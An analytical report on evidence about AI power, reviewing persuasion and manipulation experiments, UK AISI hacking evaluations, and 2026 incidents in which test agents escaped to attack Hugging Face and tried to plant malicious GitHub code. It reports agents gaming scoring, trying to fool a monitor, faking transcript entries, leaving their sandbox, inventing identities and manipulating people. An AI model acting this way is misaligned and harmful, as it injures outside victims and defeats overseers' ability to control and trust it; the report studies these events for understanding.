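The policy positions in these studies were often ones that people had thought little about. Persuading people about candidates in a national election is a harder test. In 2025 *Nature* published experiments by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. For the American part, the researchers recruited 2,306 citizens before the 2024 presidential election and matched each at random with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Unlike participants in some other studies, these participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

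Science in Poland reported that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points. One plausible reason is that Americans had already heard nearly everything about Trump.

In a commentary on the experiments, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) compare this with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, because the experiments measured support on a scale rather than votes, and participants had agreed to pay attention, unlike people who see advertisements. About a third of the effect in the United States remained after a month. The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed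 policy than personality. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims, although every chatbot had instructions to stick to the facts.

A two-point shift in the right voters could decide a close race, as the earlier example of 5,000 switched votes showed. But someone would first have to get those voters to talk to a chatbot that argues for the other side.

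### From opinions to actions

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues involved money, because changing what people tell a researcher is a modest kind of power. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity after talking with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI about something non-political. The researchers told Claude to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

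Compared with the non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a lead of 14.7 pence, or 14.7 percentage points of the £1 bonus. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave were more generous. The AI's lead is impressive because the canvassers were raising money for their own cause, but participants had received the bonus only a few minutes earlier, which made it very easy to give away.

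Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter a name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed these steps. A conversation with an AI system raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, which had 8,000 participants, and by 19.7 points in the second, which had 9,950.

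These figures are closer to Dahl's measure than the opinion results are, because a person either signs or doesn't, whereas a 13-point shift in how strongly people agree with a policy can't be read as a probability. Dahl's M, averaged over the participants in the second experiment, is about 0.20.

The same researchers found no reliable correlation between the AI's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. If persuasion worked by first changing people's minds and then letting them act accordingly, the versions of the AI that changed the most minds should also have collected the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions but the least effective of the eight for getting signatures,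 although it still raised signing by 16.2 pp. Letting the model mix all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 pp, followed by asking people to plan exactly when and how they would act.

A weak relationship could have gone unnoticed, because the correlations were estimated from only eight or fifteen points and the strategies differed little in their effect on signing. But the researchers also found that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

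Weber's definition of power concerns getting one's way despite resistance, and a person who already agrees with a petition but hasn't signed it offers very little resistance. The AI looks more like a good organiser here than a hypnotist. Organisers do have power, since a movement with many sympathisers and no signatures achieves little. But the two findings together don't show that AI can turn opponents into activists in these seven-minute conversations.

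### Experiments on manipulation

None of the results so far shows whether people changed their minds for good reasons. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind set out to study manipulation directly by testing the company's own Gemini 3 Pro.

Nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India covered public policy, investing and health. In the investing task, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then talked with Gemini, which had secret instructions to push them towards one of the funds. Others turned over cards with one-sided arguments instead. At the end, people could stake part of a real bonus on the choice they had made.

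The researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal in both versions of the experiment. In the first, they told it to use particular manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the second, they told it not to deceive anybody or invent information. Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight techniques. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's messages in the first version and 8.8% in the second, so Gemini sometimes used manipulative techniques when it had been given the goal but not told to use them.

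More manipulation did not generally bring more success. On public policy, both versions of Gemini influenced people more than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. In the investing task, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions people already held, but no better at reversing them or at getting people to stake money. Gemini performed poorly on health. The version without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's opinions, while the manipulative version reversed more opinions than either the cards or the other version.

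Results for individual techniques were also mixed. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to in conversations where it spoke badly of an outside group. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made. Gemini may also have appealed to guilt when a conversation was already going badly, in which case the appeal would not have caused the failure.

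The study's findings are fairly limited. A current model will manipulate people if told to, and occasionally when only given a goal. On money and politics, it influences people more than a set of cards does. The study didn't compare Gemini with human persuaders, so the results don't show whether it manipulates better than a practised salesman. People in India also responded so differently from those in Britain and the United States that a result from one country is a poor guide to another.

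### Acting against one's own interests

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect control to remain mainly with people, predicted in 2025 that AI would not be able to do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

The debaters and canvassers lost despite their training, but this does not refute the prediction, which concerns a particular kind of persuasion. People give up nothing when they agree with a policy on a questionnaire. Giving 20 pence to Save the Children does cost them money, but people often give to charity because they want to, and most would not say that doing so had harmed them. Most of the petitions were popular with the people who signed them.

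*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether chatbots could steer people towards sponsored products. About 61% of people chose a sponsored product when the chatbot openly tried to persuade them, and 55.5% did when they had also been warned and the products were labelled as sponsored. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intentions, only 40.7% did. Because sellers and buyers have different interests, the chatbots could have been leading people to act against their own. But people steered by a chatbot valued their choices at least as much as people who had chosen freely. Perhaps the products suited them, or perhaps the chatbot had also persuaded them to like the products. The experiment did not compare the chatbots with human salespeople.

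The closest thing to a test is a quiz experiment that Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues first published in 2025. Participants earned money for correct answers, while a language model or a paid human tried to persuade them to choose a right or wrong answer. The model was better than the humans at getting people to accept wrong answers, which went against those people's interests and measurably reduced their earnings. But the human persuaders were ordinary online participants who could earn a bonus, so the result doesn't refute the prediction about trained people. The quiz-takers also thought they were helping themselves, and it is easier to talk someone into a wrong answer about geography than into something they can see will hurt them.

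No experiment described here therefore tests the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor stated it. The contests with experts provide half of a test and the quiz provides the other half, but nobody seems to have combined them. A small combined test would not be hard to run. Debaters and AI systems could both try to talk people into taking £1 when £2 was on offer. Larger stakes would be a problem because, as Akbulut and colleagues say of their own work, researchers can't ethically cause people real harm to see whether a machine can do it.

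The existing results weaken the prediction that AI systems will fail to persuade people who have more to lose. Since the systems beat the debaters, anyone who still expects them to fail needs to explain why self-interest would cancel their advantage. One plausible explanation is that the AI relied on making many claims that people didn't check, and people check more carefully when a mistake would hurt them. That last part is a guess about human behaviour.

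### What the experiments leave out

Everyone in these studies had volunteered to take part in online research, usually for pay. The AI's lead over human persuaders held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, including those defined by age and political views, but they could not examine people who would never join such a study. Payment also gave participants a reason to keep paying attention, whereas people outside an experiment can leave a chatbot they find tiresome. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 paper describes getting people to sustain long political conversations as perhaps the most important obstacle to AI persuasion. That seems right for an unfamiliar chatbot, but it applies less to an assistant that people already consult every day.

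The persuader and listener were also strangers who talked for 14 minutes, which is too short to show the effects of long acquaintance. Much of the influence people have over one another comes from knowing each other for years, so an AI that beats an unknown debater by 5 points might be far less persuasive than a close relative of the listener. An AI might also be more persuasive than these results suggest if it had helped people for a long time and they had come to trust it.

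The experiments also left out rival messages. Participants heard one side, from one persuader, and gave their answers straight away. In a real campaign they would also hear from opponents, newspapers and friends, and Vargiu and Nai point out that they could avoid sources they disliked. If both sides used equally good chatbots, the effects might largely cancel. An experiment in which each person talks to two opposing AI systems could test this.

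The last omission matters most for deciding who holds the power, because a researcher chose the goal in every experiment with an AI persuader. Claude tried to raise money for Save the Children because the researchers assigned it that goal, and it would have discussed recycling if they had assigned it to the control group. On Lazar's conditions, the people running the study held most of the power in these conversations. Gemini's unrequested appeals to fear are a partial exception, because the model chose the means, but researchers still chose the aim.

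The experiments measure a capability that an AI system with aims of its own could use, if one existed. They can't show how often such aims arise. The results might also differ for a system trying to avoid being switched off, since its listener would be alert, suspicious and have the authority to end the conversation.

### How developers and the EU class the risk

Developers and regulators disagree about how seriously to take persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its 2023 policy for dangerous capabilities, listed persuasion as one of four categories to track, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous action. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025 and said it would deal with it through its rules for how models behave and what customers may use them for, including limits on political campaigning.

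Google DeepMind made the opposite change in September 2025, when the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework added harmful manipulation to the capabilities that can trigger extra precautions. The company is concerned that a model could change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings substantially enough to cause severe harm on a large scale. It used the methods that Akbulut and colleagues describe to assess Gemini 3 Pro for this capability.

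The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The other three are loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing the code is voluntary. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues note.

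Both Google DeepMind's threshold and the Act depend on serious harm, which the experiments have to avoid causing. An evaluator can report that a model changed how people invested in an imaginary fund, but then has to judge how it would affect what they do with their real savings. OpenAI decided to stop tracking persuasion before the contests with debaters and canvassers. Because the effects faded so quickly, those results don't show that the decision was wrong, but they remove one possible argument for it, that AI systems persuade no better than the people already doing the job.

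## Tests of how well AI systems attack computer networks

Hacking is easier to score than persuasion, because a program either gets control of a computer or it doesn't. Much of the best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests new AI models. It gives them short, separate hacking tasks, estimates the longest task each model can complete, and has them attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges.

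### Single tasks and how long they take people

In a typical single task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's suite has 95 single tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

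A success rate means little without knowing how hard the tasks are, so AISI also gives each task a length, which is the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. It then works out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

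These lengths have grown roughly exponentially. If they double every d months, then after t months

length = starting length × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026, it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. In a year, 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out of the data. Lyptus Research, a separate group, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 using a 50% success rate, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

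Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they mark a faster trend, partly because its tasks are now too easy. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text a model could process on each task to keep results comparable with older models' results. The estimates are good evidence of rapid progress up to early 2026, but they can't show the length of the longest tasks the newest models can complete.

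### Attacks on a whole network

A real break-in usually takes many steps across several computers. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI began building its own ranges (simulated networks) because single tasks were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented how defenders monitor a network.

One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and attempts a 32-step attack, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

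With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be luck. Even if it is real, the newer version may have improved only slightly at each step. Suppose every step had the same chance of success, p, and the model had one try at each. The chance of finishing would be p³², so

- a model that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes about 3% of its attacks;
- one that succeeds at 96.3% finishes 30%;
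- one that succeeds at 98.4% finishes 60%.

Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again, so this is only a rough guide. But it explains how models can go from finishing almost no long attacks to finishing most of them without a dramatic change in skill.

A 30% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If failed attempts have no consequences and don't affect one another, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. On a well-guarded network, however, the first failure might alert a defender who then locks the attacker out. "The Last Ones" has no such defenders, and AISI did not penalise models for actions that would have set off security alerts.

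### Reaching industrial controls

AISI's "Cooling Tower" range is the most relevant to whether a system without a body can affect the physical world. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery in factories and power stations.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not finish this range. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers. A month later, AISI reported that the newer version had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had completed it.

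Human hackers have already damaged equipment and cut off electricity through industrial controls. "Cooling Tower" adds evidence that an AI system can attack such controls without a person directing each step. It is weaker evidence that an AI system could cause physical damage, because the network was simulated and nobody was defending it. At a real plant, operators might notice something wrong and take over by hand, and mechanical safety devices might work regardless of the computers' commands.

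A more realistic test could have an AI agent attack equipment like that in NATO's 2026 Locked Shields exercise for teams of people. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, prepared a working power generation system with close to 70 physical control devices for the exercise. According to Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*, participants would see turbines slow down and circuit breakers open.

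### A network with no planted route

The builders of AISI's earlier ranges deliberately planted weaknesses in them, so a route through always existed. In December 2026, AISI published results from "Zero Energy", a better-protected range with no planted route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI told the models only to gain administrative control of computers in the research part of the network.

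OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

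The models had some help. AISI had disabled their safeguards and turned off a built-in Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a mistake in setting up the network also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though they still had no login details. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get in from outside.

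But real companies also make mistakes when they set up their networks. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

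### OpenAI's Critical level

On 1 September 2026, three months before those results, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy from which it had earlier removed persuasion. Astra was the first model to receive this rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- without human help, it can find flaws that software makers don't yet know about in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working ways to exploit them;
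- given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI based the rating partly on tests in which Astra attacked a web browser and an operating system, both well protected. Astra found previously unknown flaws in each and combined them into working attacks. The human experts who supervised were not allowed to suggest ideas. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the first browser Astra attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack.

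Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Gooding reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI, because the targets differed and both organisations use "hardened" for systems with varying amounts of protection. "Zero Energy" bears more directly on the second condition, because the models were given only a goal and had to find their own strategy. AISI's researchers thought it supported a Critical rating for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

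The rating describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access, which is more than most customers can get it to do. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. OpenAI plans for the danger that somebody misuses the model and the danger that the model takes harmful actions nobody authorised. Only the second danger supports the idea that the AI system itself holds power.

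### Ability and disposition

On AISI's ranges, the researchers told the models to attack, so the results show ability, meaning what a model can do when asked. They don't show disposition, meaning what it tends to do when nobody has asked or when its instructions leave room for choice. A highly capable model may be less likely to attack unprompted than a weaker one.

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether AI models would attack targets outside their assigned task. The models were given difficult security challenges in a simulation where they appeared to have internet access. AISI looked for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people then install. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told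 not to* (2026). Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this kind of activity.

Even these figures mix disposition with ability, because a model has to attempt an attack and also succeed:

share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had attempted an attack in 40% of runs. Astra would then have succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in about 16%. The two models could therefore have been equally disposed to attack and differed only in skill. Comparing their dispositions would require counting all attempts, including failed ones.

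OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an earlier version of the test in which clearer instructions made this behavior much rarer. It occurred in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Most of the attacks therefore seem to depend on a gap in the instructions. Two in 500 is still a high rate for a system that people use millions of times, although most uses are very different from a security challenge on which earlier attempts have failed.

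Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes went ahead even after writing in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. It also often wrote there that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly identified a simulation, the test would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets. However, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before attacking them, so a model's belief that its environment is simulated offers little protection to real targets.

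OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them very hard security tasks and placed a tempting target nearby that they had no permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach such targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A model's disposition evidently depends on the situation, so one number can't summarize it. AISI also found in July 2026 that every model it tested for cheating in security challenges tried to cheat, meaning that it tried to reach a goal by a shortcut that broke the rules or went outside the task.

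In AISI's test, Astra attacked outside targets while trying to complete its assigned challenge. Nobody had asked for these attacks, just as nobody had asked Gemini to appeal to fear. Under Lazar's conditions, the case for saying that Astra held some power of its own is stronger than the case for Gemini, because Astra's attacks reached people and projects that the task did not involve. But the attacks are not evidence that Astra had a goal of its own.

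### What access to a machine is worth

Attackers usually break into a computer to achieve some other goal. The table lists four things an attacker might gain and how far AISI's three ranges tested each.

| Gain | Possible use | What the ranges tested |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Fraud, blackmail or selling secrets | Taking over a company network in "The Last Ones" |
| Money | Paying people or buying services | Nothing directly |
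| Computing capacity | Running other programs | Administrative control of computers in "Zero Energy", but not what an attacker could then run on them |
| Equipment | Stopping or damaging machinery | An attack on simulated industrial controls in "Cooling Tower" |

The evidence is best for data theft. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* describes "The Last Ones" as a data extraction attack, and administrative control of a research network would normally give access to its secrets. But someone still has to find a buyer for stolen secrets or a victim to blackmail, and the ranges don't test those steps.

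Stolen money is harder to keep than stolen data, since a bank may block or reverse a payment. The value of computing capacity depends on whose computers an AI system takes over. A large AI model needs specialised chips, so a system that took over an ordinary office network probably could not run a copy of itself there.

### Defenders, detection and safeguards

Nobody tries to stop the attack in AISI's published ranges, which is their most important omission. Even "Zero Energy", which ran automatic protection software on its computers, had no person or AI system responding to intrusions. A 15-hour attack would give an alert security team plenty of time to notice it and disconnect the affected machines. Haigh said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

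Earlier models did poorly when they faced more resistance. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes tests published in June that included honeypots, which are decoy systems that reveal an intruder. The AI systems set off the honeypots, left warning signs for defenders and performed inconsistently from one run to the next. The researchers concluded that these systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. The results came out before GPT-6 Astra's release, and newer models may do better. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that success on an undefended range carries over to a defended one.

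Other omissions are harder to assess. "Zero Energy" had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, forgotten equipment that accumulates in a large organisation. Users and old equipment could give an attacker more ways in, but unfamiliar equipment could also slow it down. AISI regards its results as a minimum because larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve a model's performance.

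In a real attack, an attacker would also have to get past the safeguards that AISI switched off for its test. Those safeguards are weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models hacked about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap holds, open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, though the gap may be wider for attacks as difficult as "Zero Energy".

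## Incidents and everyday use outside controlled tests

In July 2026, AI agents in two sets of hacking tests reached the open internet and attacked organisations and people who had no part in the tests. Unlike the cyber ranges, these incidents involved real victims and people fighting back. Everyday use of chatbots shows how people treat AI systems over months, when no researcher has picked the topic.

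### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Over a weekend in July, a system of AI agents broke into part of its network, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When the company published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose agents they were. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own.

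OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden flag from a program by exploiting one particular flaw, and was told that any other method would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. It had also switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

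The fullest account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that many agents had accidentally received impossible tasks, because the specified flaw didn't give access to the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified flaw doesn't give access to the flag in 30% to 40% of its programs.

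Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered they could leave one another messages in a service OpenAI provided for installing software. Within five days, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents didn't need the attack even to cheat. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags and could have submitted them for full marks. They didn't, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected a second program to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to fool this program, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

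Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to find the test's answers. METR later concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The two accounts differ in emphasis. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 cited information about the scoring as a reason, and 89 cited solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR used an AI system to sort these reasons and did not have time to check its work carefully.

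According to OpenAI, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset. METR reports that the next day, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal secrets. Other agents did the same and then found a way to run their own commands on the servers. They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and in under 13 hours went from controlling one server to having administrator access on several groups of machines.

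They made limited use of this access. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem to be connected with such hacking tests. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. An employee who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Somebody who wanted to blackmail the company or sabotage its users could have done much more damage with the same access.

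### Who stopped the agents

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack while it was happening. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and by then all 11 that had done most to organise the attack were no longer running. METR thinks some outside process ended their runs but doesn't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, after its monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate serious warnings from routine ones, had flagged the break-in.

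OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, when agents were breaking further into the company's research network. OpenAI says its staff then ended the test and removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a similar run, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after a breakdown, investigators discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software service. OpenAI took it offline, set up a fresh copy, and restarted its hacking tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed these signs and failed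 to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

This only partly supports the objection that people can always switch an AI system off. The off switch worked as soon as somebody used it, and the agents did not talk anybody out of using it. METR found that the agents often tried to get round automatic security checks but reasoned only rarely, and weakly, about hiding from people. But for about a week, the people who could have switched the agents off did not know they had a reason to.

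When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack code. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. Such models are worrying because their use is unsupervised, but in this case the lack of supervision helped the defender.

### Whether the agents held power over Hugging Face

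The agents have a better claim to holding power, under Lazar's three conditions, than any system in the tests described so far. They made a substantial difference to a real company. OpenAI had not told them to attack it and did not know they were doing so. They could also have acted differently, and one of them did, writing that another agent's uploads were malicious and that it should not get involved.

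Most of the other agents joined in, although many had written that the attack was outside their task. One summed up its reasoning as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that thought of alerting a human, but none that tried.

OpenAI arguably held the power because it influenced the agents' general tendencies. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of that training happened while earlier message boards were in use, so the model may have learned the habit there. Someone at the company had known since late May that agents were getting online, so OpenAI could have expected more escapes and tried to prevent them. It therefore had some control over whether its agents escaped, but no such control over what they did next, because nobody there foresaw an attack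 on Hugging Face.

Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the US computer crime law. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, a program a student released in 1988 as an experiment, which spread far beyond his control. A court convicted the student, but a court can hold a developer responsible without deciding who had power. The worm does not meet Lazar's second condition because it copied itself by fixed rules, whereas the agents changed methods whenever something blocked them.

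It is less clear that the agents had an aim of their own. Most of what they did served the goal OpenAI had given them, which was to get a passing score. The best evidence of another aim is that some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the rest. They volunteered for experiments that could end their runs and wrote that the results would be useful to their "peers". METR mentions a more ordinary explanation from a researcher, who noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

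Some of these volunteers needed persuading. One agent promised to run an experiment that would ruin its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent wrote that it would go ahead, though METR could not confirm that it did. A third agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it. This fits Dahl's definition of power well, except that he limited it to human actors.

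Some of the agents also asked people for access to private datasets, and a few received it. One chose a stolen account for its request because the account looked well established and so more likely to win approval. Another found that it could send email from a computer the agents had broken into, and considered asking a researcher for access to a dataset, but checked with the other agents first. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, and the first agent wrote that it would not send it. Agents in the same break-in thus set different limits on how they would approach people, and nothing outside the model enforced those limits.

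### How far to trust the record

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them longer than several books, and relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR says these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and that it cannot rule out that they misled it. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

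The agents had also altered part of the evidence. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and they faked entries this way in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of them. All the fakes that METR found were small and obvious tests, but better fakes would be harder to find.

Even a perfect transcript would be weak evidence of an agent's aims, because its written reasoning can leave out what determined its behaviour. The reasoning is most convincing where it matches what the agent did, as when it wrote that it needed to know how the scoring worked and then searched Hugging Face for that information.

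The incident also doesn't show how often agents behave like this, and the rate depends heavily on which agents are counted. Of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack, more than 90% joined the attack. But most of the agents OpenAI launched never found the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. Neither figure shows what would happen in ordinary use, where few tasks are impossible and OpenAI's safeguards are on.

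METR did not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR listed the second question among those such an investigation should cover, along with whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

### Fake identities on GitHub

At the end of the same month, agents that AISI was testing tried to deceive people as well as computers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a challenge on a cyber range. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

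In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used program on GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. It researched the program's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

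The agent also sent files to people through an online transfer service and tried to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One member of the public suspected a trick and opened the code only inside an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, although it says some of the actions had a limited effect.

On 28 July, monitoring by AISI's security staff flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff ended the test within an hour by shutting down every run. By then the agents had been active for up to three days. AISI had not been monitoring the test itself in real time.

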